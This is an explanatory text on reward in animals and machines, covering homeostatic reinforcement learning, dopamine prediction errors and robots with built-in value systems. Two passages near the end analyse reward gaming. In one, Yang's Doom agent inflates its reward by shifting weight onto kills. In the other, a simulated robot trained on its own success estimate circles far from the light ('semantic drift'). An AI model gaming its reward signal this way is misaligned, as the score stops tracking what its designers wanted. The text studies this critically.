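TD and PVLV both take the size of the innate reward as given, although in animals it depends on the body's needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's idea of drive reduction and turned it into a formula. Each internal variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point. Drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

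reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10, its drive is the squared distance from that point, and reward is the reduction in drive. A meal adds 3 to its energy. At level 4, the meal reduces the distance from 6 to 3, giving a reward of 36 − 9 = 27. At level 9, the same meal takes the animal past the set point to 12, giving a reward of 1 − 4 = −3. The meal has changed from a reward to a punishment without any change in the food or any learning by the animal. An animal that starts at level 4 and eats three such meals receives rewards of 27, 9 and then −9.

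Squaring the distance makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With plain distance, the first two of those meals would each give a reward of 3. The model can also let needs compete by raising the distance for each need to the fourth power, adding the results and taking the square root. With energy alone, this gives the same numbers as before. But if the animal at energy level 4 is also 6 units short of water, the meal reduces drive from about 50.9 to 37.1, giving a reward of about 14 instead of 27. This fits experiments in which one strong need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy another, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

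Discounting has a biological purpose in this model, which is to make an animal prefer eating now to starving first. An animal at level 4 that goes straight to 10 earns 36. If it first starves down to 0, it gets 36 − 100 = −64, then earns 100 for eating back up to 10. The total is again 36, so an animal that did not discount would be indifferent between the two routes. With γ at 0.9 and the recovery one step later, starving first is worth only −64 + 90 = 26. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

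Learned value lets an animal act before a need arises, which Hull's theory struggled to explain. For example, alcohol lowers body temperature, but when experimenters injected animals with alcohol after a distinctive cue each day, the drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day, they presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Warming up at a normal temperature temporarily increases drive but yields more total reward over the episode because it prevents a larger deviation. A simulated agent with homeostatic reward learned the same response.

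### Is taste a reward or a prediction?

Digestion takes time, but dopamine neurons respond to food almost at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain computes the reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of what the food will do for the body. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. Only the animals that could taste the water switched to the yellow key. On this view, the estimate can be wrong, and saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness suggests calories that it does not contain.

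Newer evidence gives more weight to what happens after swallowing. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* describes experiments that separated the taste of a fluid from its later effect on the body. Rehydration after swallowing was enough to produce robust learning, which required dopamine neurons. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus passed on information about the body's water balance, while thirst neurons elsewhere controlled how strongly the dopamine system responded to it. These results conflict with a model in which water that the animal can't taste produces no reward. One possible explanation is that an animal that swallows a fluid can link the later benefit to its taste, whereas an animal that receives it through a stomach tube can link the benefit only to the peck.

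Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, go further and argue that the primary reward of food consists entirely of signals that arise inside the body during digestion, mostly without awareness. They class earlier signals as secondary or "proxy" rewards, which help an animal learn and plan but do not sustain the behaviour. Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, describe this learning, in which a flavour gains value if energy follows it and loses value if illness does. Some appetites for particular nutrients may also arise this way. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, an animal that lacks a vitamin can come to prefer a food that contains it because the animal feels better some time after eating that food, so evolution did not have to make every useful flavour rewarding.

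Sugar is therefore hard to classify. Its sweetness is rewarding before any experience, like an innate reward, but if Weber and colleagues are right, it should become much less rewarding when energy never follows. Sweetness may be best understood as an evolved prediction of energy that experience can correct.

The two views also explain overeating differently. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, very tasty food earns a bonus reward that does not depend on need. With a bonus of 4, the meal at level 9 earns 1 instead of −3, so the animal eats past its set point. Sung and Small argue that a regular unhealthy diet makes people less sensitive to the internal signals that normally set the value of food, and they reject pleasure as the driver of obesity.

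### Need changes the value of cues

An animal's needs affect learned value as well as innate reward. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons while animals responded to cues for food and water. Many of the same neurons responded to both. When the experimenters stimulated neurons that promote hunger, the response to food cues grew larger than it was in natural hunger, but the response to water cues did not grow. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the homeostatic model to a similar pattern, in which the dopamine response to salt depends on whether the body needs it.

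An ordinary adaptive critic could reproduce the result with food cues if hunger were one of its inputs, because it would learn separate values for "food cue while hungry" and "food cue while full". But this works only for needs the animal has already experienced. In a harder case that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported in 2013, rats learned to keep away from a lever that signalled a squirt of extremely salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt in their new state. A critic that had stored only a low value for the lever would have needed at least one pleasant taste of salt to raise that value.

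One explanation, the theory of incentive salience, is that the brain multiplies a cue's stored value by a factor that reflects present need. Keramati and Gutkin object that this can't explain why animals warmed themselves before the alcohol arrived, because their temperature was still normal and they had no present need. The brain may instead remember what each cue leads to, such as salt or cold, and work out how good or bad that would be. Either way, the rats had learned more about the lever than a single number for its value.

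### Innate responses that get in the way

Evolution also gave animals innate responses to things that predict reward, and these can override what an animal has learned about its actions. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes several cases from the work of Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertisements. They trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank in return for food. The pigs worked quickly at first, but over several weeks they began to drop the coins, root at them with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig came to need about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and wasn't earning enough to eat. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box and pulling them out again, much as raccoons handle food in the wild.

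Rubbing and rooting the coins delayed the food, so the reward did not teach the animals to do it. An actor trained by TD errors should have learned to stop. The likely cause is that the coin acquired learned value because it predicted food, and pigs root at things that predict food. This also explains why the trouble began late, since the animals treated the coins more like food as they learned that coins lead to food.

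Pigeons show the conflict in a simpler form. They peck at a key that lights up shortly before grain arrives. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams set up an experiment in which any peck at the lit key cancelled the grain, but many pigeons kept pecking.

Dayan, Niv, Seymour and Daw modelled this in *The Misbehavior of Value and the Discipline of the Will* (2006). Their simulated animal learns which actions bring reward, but one innate response also gets a bonus based on the learned value of the situation, whatever that response leads to. In a simplified version, grain is worth 1, so the pigeon's learned score is 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking. Pecking also gets an innate bonus of twice the lit key's learned value. When that value is above 0.5, the pigeon pecks and loses the grain, so the value falls. Once it is below 0.5, the pigeon holds back and gets the grain, so the value rises again.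 The value hovers around 0.5, and the pigeon loses about half of its grain. More practice does not help, because the pigeon's estimates are already correct. If the innate bonus were less than the key's value, the pigeon would learn to hold back.

PVLV links such responses to dopamine. The dopamine burst at a cue comes early enough to strengthen movements towards the cue, but the burst at the food comes too late. Damage to the central amygdala before training severely impairs this learned approach, but damage after training does not, which suggests that the central amygdala helps an animal acquire the habit and is not needed to perform it. Animals also vary in what they approach. *Learning what to approach* (Eshel and Steinberg, 2018) discusses an experiment in which a simple change to the task altered both the animals' strategy and their dopamine release.

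Innate responses may have survived evolution because they are fast and usually right. An animal that had to learn to avoid predators by trial and error would often die before it learned. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated agents with a similar bias that search for a hidden target. The agents learn which radio cues predict good or bad outcomes, and a rule set by the designers turns those predictions into a tendency to approach or avoid. Agents with this bias learned faster and explored more safely. The simulations did not include a task like the pigeons', in which approaching a good cue is a mistake.

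### One error signal or many?

The early recordings suggested that dopamine neurons broadcast the same number to much of the brain. Schultz and colleagues noted that a single number can indicate that something went better than expected but not what it was, so an agent that learned from it alone might approach food when thirsty. They concluded that other brain structures must keep track of the details.

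Later recordings found more variety among dopamine neurons. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports that, in mammals, dopamine responds to threat and novelty, its activity changes with movement, and some dopamine cells respond to important events whether good or bad. In one experiment, mice in a virtual maze saw towers on both sides and earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. Different dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, the direction of its view, or towers on one side, but most of them responded similarly to the reward.

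A feature-specific version of the TD error can explain this pattern. Suppose the brain computes value as a sum of contributions from different features of the situation, and each dopamine neuron receives only some of them. If a step through the maze raises the contribution from tower counts by 0.3 and lowers the contribution from position by 0.1, one neuron signals 0.3 and another −0.1. These sum to 0.2, the ordinary TD error without discounting. When the reward arrives, every neuron receives a share of it, so they all respond. The account also implies that neurons tuned to towers should respond more to a tower on the side that already has more towers, because it makes a correct choice more likely, and the mouse recordings showed this too.

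*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a visual signal in dopamine neurons that connect to one part of the striatum. The signal is consistent with the feature-specific account, because that part of the striatum receives direct input from the visual cortex and responds to images even before training. But the signal could also come from the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, and then it would not be evidence for the account.

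Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite these varied errors as evidence against the assumption that animals learn from a scalar reward, meaning a single number. They also read Weber and colleagues as showing that several independent pathways carry reward signals from the body to the dopamine system. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* is about one such pathway, the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain.

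Neither finding rules out a scalar reward. Feature-specific prediction errors add up to the ordinary prediction error, so the variety among neurons may only reflect how the brain distributes the computation. Several bodily signals can also feed into one number, as hunger and thirst do in the homeostatic model, and Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many needs does not refute scalar reward. They mainly question whether one number can express every goal, which dopamine recordings cannot settle.

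Dopamine responses to a change of flavour are harder for the TD account to explain. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats that expected a certain number of drops of a certain flavour. The neurons fired more when an extra drop arrived, as TD predicts, but they also fired more when only the flavour changed. A change of flavour alone should produce no TD error if the rats valued both flavours equally. A simpler reading is that dopamine also helps animals learn which particular outcome to expect, although TD could still explain the result if surprise is itself slightly rewarding.

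Several rival accounts build on findings like this one. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) reviews evidence that dopamine errors support learning about how events are related, as well as how valuable they are. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, discuss theories in which dopamine signals how surprising an event is, whether it is better or worse than expected. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022 that animals learn backwards from meaningful events such as rewards. In their account, the brain works out which events tend to precede a meaningful event, and dopamine marks the events worth explaining in this way. Luke Coddington and colleagues argued in 2023 that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from its actions, and that the error itself comes from elsewhere.

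### What remains of the TD account

The best-supported part of the TD account is that dopamine activity at the time of a reward depends on how the reward compares with what the animal expected. PVLV and the feature-specific account both keep this comparison, and the blocking experiment shows that an extra burst of dopamine activity at that moment can produce learning. The transfer of the response from the reward to the cue is also well established. The gradual shift in mice suggests that the brain at least sometimes passes value back through the moments in between.

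The evidence no longer supports the idea that every dopamine neuron sends the same number, or that animals learn only value from the signal. The TD account was also never meant to explain where the reward, r(t), comes from. In animals, the body's needs help set r(t), and they can change a cue's appeal before the animal has had a chance to relearn the cue's value. An artificial critic with a fixed reward and one stored value per state can't make this kind of immediate adjustment, though a designer could add internal variables to its reward and a model of what each cue leads to.

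## What have robots with built-in value systems shown?

Researchers have been building innate value systems into machines since about 1990. Gerald Edelman's group, one of the first to do so, wanted to test a theory of the brain rather than build a useful robot.

Edelman began by observing that no two brains have the same wiring. Nerve cells multiply, migrate and die partly by chance as a brain develops, so each animal ends up with its own set of slightly different local circuits. A program that depended on one exact wiring would fail in another animal, so Edelman proposed that brains learn by selection. Selection acts on neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Unlike animals in natural selection, these groups don't reproduce, so success changes only the strength of their connections.

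An innate value system scores the result of a movement and does not specify how to make it. In an example from Rohde and Di Paolo, a value system for reaching becomes active when the hand comes close to its target. An arm with several joints can reach the target in many ways, and the same value system would work for a long arm, a short arm or one with a stiff elbow.

### From a simulated arm to real blocks

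Darwin III is a creature with a movable eye, a four-jointed arm with a sense of touch at the tip, and built-in values that favour seeing over not seeing. Its designers specified its anatomy and values but none of its behaviour, and they moved objects across its field of view at random. At first its arm waved in all directions, but with experience it learned to follow the objects with its eye and reach for them. In another test, it had eight trials with each of 55 objects and learned to tell striped, bumpy ones from the rest. No two copies of Darwin III behaved identically, because each began with different random activity, but they all moved towards the behaviour that their values favoured.

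Designers can accidentally leave hints in a simulated world. To avoid this, the group gave the next nervous system, Darwin IV, a real body called NOMAD, a wheeled device a metre high with a camera and a magnetic snout. A supercomputer ran the nervous system and controlled the body by radio. The robot learned to track a light moving on a random path, and to approach coloured blocks and carry them to a home position. The snout also sensed how well a block conducted electricity, and this contact triggered the value signal. After a series of contacts, the robot could sort the blocks by how much light they reflected, wherever they lay. The designers had built in the significance of conductivity, and the robot had learned to associate conductivity with a block's appearance.

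Edelman reports that Darwin III showed no consistent behaviour without its value networks, and that Darwin IV failed to sort when the experimenters cut or disturbed its value circuits. These results show that the machines needed the value signal, but they are a weak test of the theory. The signal controls whether connections change, so removing it stops most of the useful learning, whatever it represents. A better control would deliver the signal at random moments.

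Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier turned Edelman's approach into advice for engineers. Under their "value principle", a designer should give a robot a value system and a way of learning from it, and let behaviour organise itself instead of programming each one. They also saw a trade-off, since a very specific value system leaves little room for new behaviour and a very general one gives the robot too little guidance. For example, a robot that values only the grip of a six-centimetre cube has little reason to learn about balls, whereas one that values any movement may spin on the spot.

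### The value-gated learning rule

The robot's value system sends the same signal to a large number of connections, most of which had nothing to do with the result. The learning rule has to pick out the right ones. In its simplest form it is

weight change = V × η × recent input activity × recent output activity

V is the value signal and η is the learning rate. The two activity terms are the core of Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. With the value signal included, a connection changes only if it was in use shortly before something of value happened.

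The TD rule for the actor has the same form:

| Factor | Value-gated rule | TD rule for the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Signal sent to all connections | V, the response of the value system | δ, the reward plus the change in prediction |
| Learning rate | η | ζ |
| Input | Recent activity of the sending unit | The input one step earlier |
| Output | Recent activity of the receiving unit | 1 for the action taken, 0 for the others |

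The important difference between V and δ is that δ shrinks as a reward becomes predictable, while V does not. Suppose a robot approaches a striped block on every trial and then tastes something good, with V at 1, both activities at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The value-gated rule strengthens the connection from stripes to approach by 0.1 each time, so its weight reaches 1 after ten trials and 10 after a hundred. In a TD learner, the critic learns to predict the taste. If its error halves on every trial, the errors (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) add up to 2, so the actor's weight levels off at 0.2.

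If the good taste then stops, the TD errors become negative and bring the actor's weight back down to 0. Under the value-gated rule, the value signal stops too, but the weight does not change. Modellers who use this rule therefore need another way to limit and reverse learning, such as a ceiling on the weights or a slow decay. The simple rule also fails to produce blocking, because a newly added cue is just as active as the old one when the value system responds to the food.

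The rule also does not solve the temporal credit assignment problem by itself. "Recent" activity may cover a second or two, but no trace of a much earlier movement remains when the value system responds.

### Value systems that learn

Friston and colleagues addressed this problem in their 1994 simulation by making the inputs to the value system plastic as well, so that earlier cues could trigger it. The model first learned to bring a visual stimulus to the centre of its gaze, and it did this better when the value system's inputs could change. In a test of second-order conditioning, it then learned to discriminate between sounds without direct positive reinforcement, and even with slight negative reinforcement. The value system's responses also transferred from one sense to another as learning went on.

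An adaptive critic would do much the same. For example, a sight might have a learned value of 1 and follow one step after a sound, with a penalty of 0.2 on the way. With γ at 0.9, the sound's value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The sound can stay attractive despite the penalty as long as the sight keeps its value.

The two kinds of learner differ once the reward stops. When the value-gated rule adjusts an input to the value system, V enters the formula twice, as the value signal and as the activity of the receiving unit. If a sound alone produces a V of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the sound's connection grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025, each time the sound occurs, even without a reward. PVLV avoids this runaway growth. A TD critic in the same position would get an error of −0.5 and lower its prediction. Adding a decay term to the value-gated rule can limit the growth, but then the balance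 between growth and decay determines how long a cue keeps its value.

Olaf Sporns, Nikolaus Almassy and Gerald Edelman tested acquired value in a robot, Darwin V, and published the results in 2000. *Neurorobotics*, a 2018 retrospective on the field, describes the robot as able to learn preferences and predict the value of objects. "Taste", again a measure of conductivity, triggered the value system innately, and the robot could learn to trigger the value system at the sight of the blocks. When the researchers disabled acquired value, the value signal no longer transferred from taste to earlier stimuli, and the robot quickly lost its learned aversions.

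A robot that has learned to back away from bad blocks no longer tastes them, so its innate value system receives no taste input and the learned avoidance fades. In a robot with acquired value, the sight of a bad block triggers the value signal while the robot retreats, which strengthens the avoidance. The same mechanism could keep the robot away from blocks that have since become harmless, because it would never taste them again.

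This experiment is better evidence about acquired value than the lesions in Darwin IV are about innate value. The robot kept its innate value system and could still learn, so the researchers could see which abilities depended on the plastic inputs.

Edelman (2007), in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, describes a later machine, Darwin VII, that performed a similar task. It drove around a walled area and picked up metal cubes with a gripper. Cubes with striped tops conducted electricity well and emitted a 3.9 kHz tone, while cubes with white blobs conducted poorly and emitted a 3.3 kHz tone. At first only taste (the cube's conductivity) could make the robot accept or reject a cube, and it picked up both kinds equally often. The experimenters trained seven "subjects", which shared one body and the same general anatomy but had different random wiring. After ten cubes of each kind,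 the group responded correctly to sight and sound alone more than 90 per cent of the time.

Darwin VII's value system responds to good and bad tastes alike, so its signal indicates only that something important has happened. Fixed connections from the taste sensors to the motor areas distinguish good from bad. A strong taste activates the units for approach, and a weak one activates the units for retreat. The value signal then strengthens the connections that link the cube's appearance to the active units. The robot therefore needs both of its innate components, the value signal that gates learning and the pair of reflexes. A TD error can be positive or negative, so a TD learner can learn what to do without a reflex that first produces the right action, although it may need many more attempts.

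The timing of the value signal is also innate, since the designers chose it. In Darwin VII, the signal builds up after the robot tastes something, peaks after about a second and fades within two. If a robot's movements took much longer, the signal would strengthen the wrong movements.

Darwin X, from the same group, learned places instead of objects. It explored a 16-by-14-foot enclosure with coloured paper on the walls and a disc of black paper on the black floor. Its camera couldn't detect the disc, but an infrared sensor responded when the robot was almost on top of it. This was the only event that triggered the value system. The median search time for nine subjects fell from 532 seconds in the first four of 16 trials to 224 seconds in the last four. After about eight trials, the robot generally went straight to the disc from several starting points. It had learned to find the disc by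 using the coloured paper, which had no innate value.

### Novelty as a built-in reward

Nothing about an innate value system requires it to respond to taste or touch. Huang and Weng, in *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, gave a robot an innate interest in what it cannot predict. Before each action, the robot retrieves a prediction of what its sensors will show afterwards. Novelty is the mismatch between this prediction and the actual reading:

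novelty = √( average of (predicted − actual)² / σ² )

The average is over all sensor readings, such as the pixels of an image, and σ² is the usual squared error for each reading. Novelty is 0 if the prediction is perfect and about 1 if every pixel is off by its usual amount.

The robot combines novelty with the rewards and punishments that a human trainer gives with "good" and "bad" buttons. Punishment has the largest weight and novelty the smallest. For example, if the weights are 0.5 for punishment, 0.3 for reward and 0.2 for novelty, a novelty of 1 adds 0.2 and a press of the "bad" button subtracts 0.5. The robot learns from the total using Q-learning, a TD method that learns a value for each action in each situation and needs no separate actor.

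In simulation, the robot could keep looking in one direction or turn its head left or right. Huang and Weng initially favored staying still, so the robot began by staring. It soon predicted the view correctly, so novelty fell to zero and the value of staring dropped. Turning its head was novel for a few steps, and then the value of turning dropped too. After about 300 steps, every action had a value near 0 and the robot chose at random. The researchers compare this to babies getting bored by a constant stimulus.

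They then simulated a moving toy by showing a randomly chosen image whenever the robot looked straight ahead. The robot could never predict the image, so it kept looking. When a trainer punished staring and rewarded turning right, the robot turned right almost every time. SAIL, a physical robot the size of a person, also turned to follow a toy that moved from one side to the other. The simulation isolates the effect of novelty better, because SAIL's trainers rewarded it for looking at the toy in its first position.

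The random toy also reveals a weakness. The robot has nothing to learn from it, but novelty rewards it for watching indefinitely. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer proposed learning progress as an alternative. The agent's reward is then the fall in its prediction error rather than the error itself:

learning progress = earlier error − present error

A blank wall produces prediction errors of 0, so neither a novelty seeker nor a progress seeker earns anything. A flickering screen might produce errors of 1, 1 and 1. The novelty seeker then earns 1 each time, while the progress seeker earns nothing because the errors don't shrink. A toy that moves in a regular pattern might produce errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The progress seeker earns the drop in error, 0.5 and then 0.25, and moves on once it has learned the pattern.

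### Four value systems on one robot

Most of these proposals appeared on different robots with different learning methods, which made them hard to compare. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, ran four value systems on the same machine, a Lego robot shaped roughly like a crab. One motor drove the legs on its left side and another those on its right. The robot could sense the position of each motor, its own tilt and its acceleration. It had no task, and the value system supplied its only reward:

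- Novelty rewarded postures that the robot had not sensed for a while.
- Interest rewarded moderate novelty and penalised postures that were too familiar.
- Competence rewarded postures that the robot could repeat while still improving its predictions of reward.
- The baseline gave a random reward between −1 and 1.

The random baseline provides a control that the Darwin lesions lacked, because the robot still receives a signal and learns from it. Merrick ran each system five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour, and measured how much of that time the robot spent repeating a cycle of postures. All three motivated systems produced significantly more repetition than random reward, so the content of the signal mattered, not just its presence.

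Merrick found no statistical difference among the three in the total amount of repetition, though a difference could easily go undetected with five runs each. The timing of the repetition did differ. Robots that sought novelty or interest repeated a behaviour briefly and returned to it up to three times, while robots that sought competence repeated a behaviour for longer and then tended not to return to it. Novelty most often led to cycles of three actions, interest and competence to cycles of two, and random reward to holding a single posture.

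None of the value systems got the crab to walk. Most of its behaviours consisted of stopping one motor and moving the other back and forth, which raised and lowered its legs. A few cycles contained as many as 106 postures but had no apparent function. In earlier work, a simpler robot with one motor for all its legs had learned a walking cycle of ten postures with a variant of competence that also penalised staying still. The same variant made the crab explore so much that it rarely settled into a behaviour early on.

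When the interest function had no penalty for very familiar postures, the robot never moved. Its starting posture kept earning a tiny positive reward, which was higher than the initial value of 0 for every action it had not tried. That robot scored very high on Merrick's measure of repetition. The system had no random exploration to make it try other actions, so a small change in the innate reward could determine whether it moved.

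Novelty also worked as well as interest with the crab's noisy sensors, which seems to contradict the problem with the random toy. Merrick attributes this to random readings not recurring consistently enough to reinforce any action. In Huang and Weng's simulation, by contrast, the robot could always find the unpredictable images by looking in the same direction. Noise therefore endangers a novelty seeker mainly when some action reliably leads to it.

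### Can an agent learn its innate values?

A more recent proposal lets the agent adjust its own value system. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, defines reward as a weighted sum of needs:

reward = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₖuₖ

Each u is a utility, which measures how much the last action served one need, and each n is the weight of that need. The agent learns these weights along with its policy, whereas in most reinforcement learning with several needs, a designer would fix them. Yang built one version on Q-learning with a deep network, and another on an actor-critic method with a separate network for the weights.

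The tests used four scenarios from a platform based on the shooting game Doom. Yang chose four utilities: health, ammunition, the reward the game gives for its goal, and the number of enemies killed. Each utility's weight began at 0.25. The comparison programs, which included standard deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation, kept these equal weights throughout. Yang reports higher average scores for the agents that learned their weights. The actor-critic version did best in three scenarios, and the Q-learning version did best in the Arena, where the agent had to survive among various enemies.

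In the Arena and in two scenarios about holding a position, the actor-critic agent learned a weight of about 1 on kills and about 0 on everything else. In a corridor where the goal was to reach a green vest, it learned weights of about 0.6 on the goal and 0.4 on kills. Yang compares the first pattern to the bravery of a hero in battle and the second to a military spy. In the two scenarios about holding a position, the Q-learning agent's weights stayed close to their starting values.

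A simpler explanation for the agent's fearlessness is that it learns its weights by maximising a reward that those same weights define. It can therefore increase its reward without changing its behaviour, by shifting weight to whichever utility is highest. Suppose one step yields utilities of −0.2 for health, −0.1 for ammunition, 0.1 for the goal and 1 for kills. With equal weights, the reward is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. With all the weight on kills, the reward for the same behaviour is 1. The agent would learn to ignore its injuries because they lower its reward, whether or not ignoring them helped it survive.

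Killing enemies helps an agent survive in these games, so the learned weights may also have been useful. One could test this by multiplying one utility by ten and checking whether the weights change with the scale. A fair comparison between the programs also needs a score that does not depend on the learned weights, but the paper does not define the score it uses.

*Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024) extends the method to teams in the strategy game StarCraft II. These teams won more often than those trained by the comparison methods in a close-range battle of seven fighters against 32 attackers and in a battle between mixed groups. Their advantage was small in a three-against-three gunfight. Yang suggests this may be due to the design of the utilities, and says that this design directly determines how well the agents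 perform and how quickly they learn.

The innate part of this "innate value system" is mostly the list of utilities and the scale on which each is measured, though the equal starting weights and the rule for changing them are also innate. The agent acquires the final weights from experience. These weights are not learned value in the usual sense, because they change what counts as reward rather than predict it.

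The importance of an animal's needs also changes, as when hunger makes food more rewarding. But these changes depend on the state of the body, and a starving animal cannot make itself better off by ceasing to care about food. Yang's agent adjusts the weights of its needs based only on the reward they produce, so it gains most by dropping a need that is hard to satisfy.

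## Can a value module be separated from behaviour?

In most robots with a value system, one component scores what happens and the others change according to the score. Julie Rutkowska, who worked on infant development and robotics at the University of Sussex, doubted that this division could explain how an agent develops. In *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development* (1996), she asked whether the value system of Darwin III, which Gerald Edelman's group built, was a vestigial "ghost in the machine", and she used the phrase again in a 1997 paper. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase to mock the idea of a mind that is separate from the body and controls it. Edelman's group had rejected that idea, but "vestigial" implies that they had kept a small part of it.

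### Goals by another name

Darwin III learns to reach because its value system responds when the hand is close to an object. An observer would also describe reaching as bringing the hand close to an object, so the designers had in effect built a description of the finished skill into the machine. Rutkowska compares this to a goal in a classical AI program. The value system determines which movements count as a success, although it doesn't plan them. Attributing the value system to evolution still leaves someone to explain how it evolved. This is a fair objection to the theory as an account of development, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect the robot's learning to fail.

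Rutkowska also asks whether Darwin III acquires a skill or only tunes an existing one. Young chicks scatter their pecks around a grain, and over a couple of weeks the pecks converge on it. In an experiment Eckhard Hess described in 1956, chicks wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. Their pecks also converged, but on a spot beside the grain. The chicks pecked more consistently with practice but did not learn to correct their aim when they missed. The comparison seems weak, because Darwin III started with no bias towards reaching and never learned to reach without its value system. If its value signal depended on touching the object, Darwin III should also correct for prisms, because reaching to the wrong place would produce no signal.

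A more practical objection is that such a robot can learn only the behaviours its value schemes strengthen. Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer built a robot that learned to tell apart objects it could grasp, objects it could push and objects it should ignore. It needed separate value schemes for grasping and pushing. The robot was physically able to slap and shake things, as infants do, but it had no value scheme to strengthen those movements. Evolution can hardly have supplied a separate value for every habit that infants pick up. In the 1997 paper, Rutkowska concluded that greater flexibility needs a "more general purpose style of value".

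That remedy faces the trade-off that Pfeifer and Scheier saw between specific and general value systems. A value scheme that responded whenever an object moved would reward grasping, pushing, slapping and shaking, but also knocking the object off the table.

Many supporters of value systems otherwise explain behaviour by the interaction of brain, body and surroundings. Pfeifer and Gomez, in *Interacting with the real world*, list the value principle but also warn that behaviour cannot be reduced to an internal mechanism. Rohde and Di Paolo found this combination puzzling and designed a simulation to test whether one part of a robot can measure how well the whole robot is doing.

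### A robot that estimates its own success

The simulated robot is round, with two wheels and two light sensors. One sensor points 60 degrees to the left and the other 60 degrees to the right. Each covers a half-circle, so both detect the same light only when it is roughly ahead. A sensor outputs 1 if it detects light and 0 if it doesn't, so its output doesn't show how far away the light is.

Simulated evolution shaped a small neural network that controls the wheels and produces one further output, an estimate of how well the robot is doing. In each trial, the robot faced four to six lights, one after another. Its fitness was

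fitness = approach score × estimate score + 0.001 × approach score

The approach score measured how much of the distance to each light the robot had closed, averaged over time. The estimate score measured how closely the output followed the robot's progress towards the light. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a robot had to do well at both. The small extra term let evolution select for light-seeking before any robot could estimate its success.

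Rohde and Di Paolo analysed a robot that used the most common strategy. Its network had no neurons between the sensors and the outputs, and its estimate depended only on which sensors detected light:

| Sensors that detect light | Estimate | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | About 0 | Slowly forward, turning slightly right |
| Right only | About 0 | Sharper turn to the right |
| Both | About 0.5 | Almost straight, drifting right |
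| Left only | About 0.8 | Turn to the left |

The estimate followed the robot's progress remarkably well, even though it counts light on the left as good and light on the right alone as bad, which makes no sense as a measure of distance. It worked because of how the robot moved. When a new light appears, the robot turns right until its left sensor detects the light. It then drives towards the light, drifting right until the light leaves the right sensor's range, and turns left to bring it back. Once it arrives, it circles anticlockwise with the light always on its left. So the left sensor stays on during the approach while the right one goes on and off, and at the light only the left one is on.

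The estimate has three levels, but its average rises gradually because the nearly straight stretches get shorter as the robot gets closer. If both sensors are on for 80 per cent of the time and only the left one is on for the other 20 per cent, the estimate averages 0.56. If those proportions are reversed, it averages 0.74.

In one trial, a new light happened to appear on the robot's left, so the estimate was high before the robot had made any progress. Rohde and Di Paolo defend the estimate as "justified optimism", because the robot was about to reach the light. On this reading, the estimate is more like a forecast of success, as the value function is in reinforcement learning, than a reward for having arrived.

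### Semantic drift

Rohde and Di Paolo then trained the robot using the estimate as its fitness. They left the estimator unchanged and let evolution adjust only the three connections from the sensors to the wheels. Light-seeking quickly decayed, even though the connections changed very little, and after 50 generations the robot avoided the light.

The estimator gives its highest output when only the left sensor detects light. With its original connections, the robot could sustain that output only by reaching the light and circling it. Once the connections can change, the robot has easier ways to get the same score. A robot that drives in a wide circle with the light on its left gets 0.8 the whole time, however far away the light is, while one that approaches the light gets only 0.5 for much of the journey.

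Rohde and Di Paolo call this "semantic drift". The estimator responded to the sensors exactly as before, but its output no longer indicated success, because the link between the two had depended on how the robot used to move. Each change in behaviour made the estimate less reliable, and that estimate then determined the next change.

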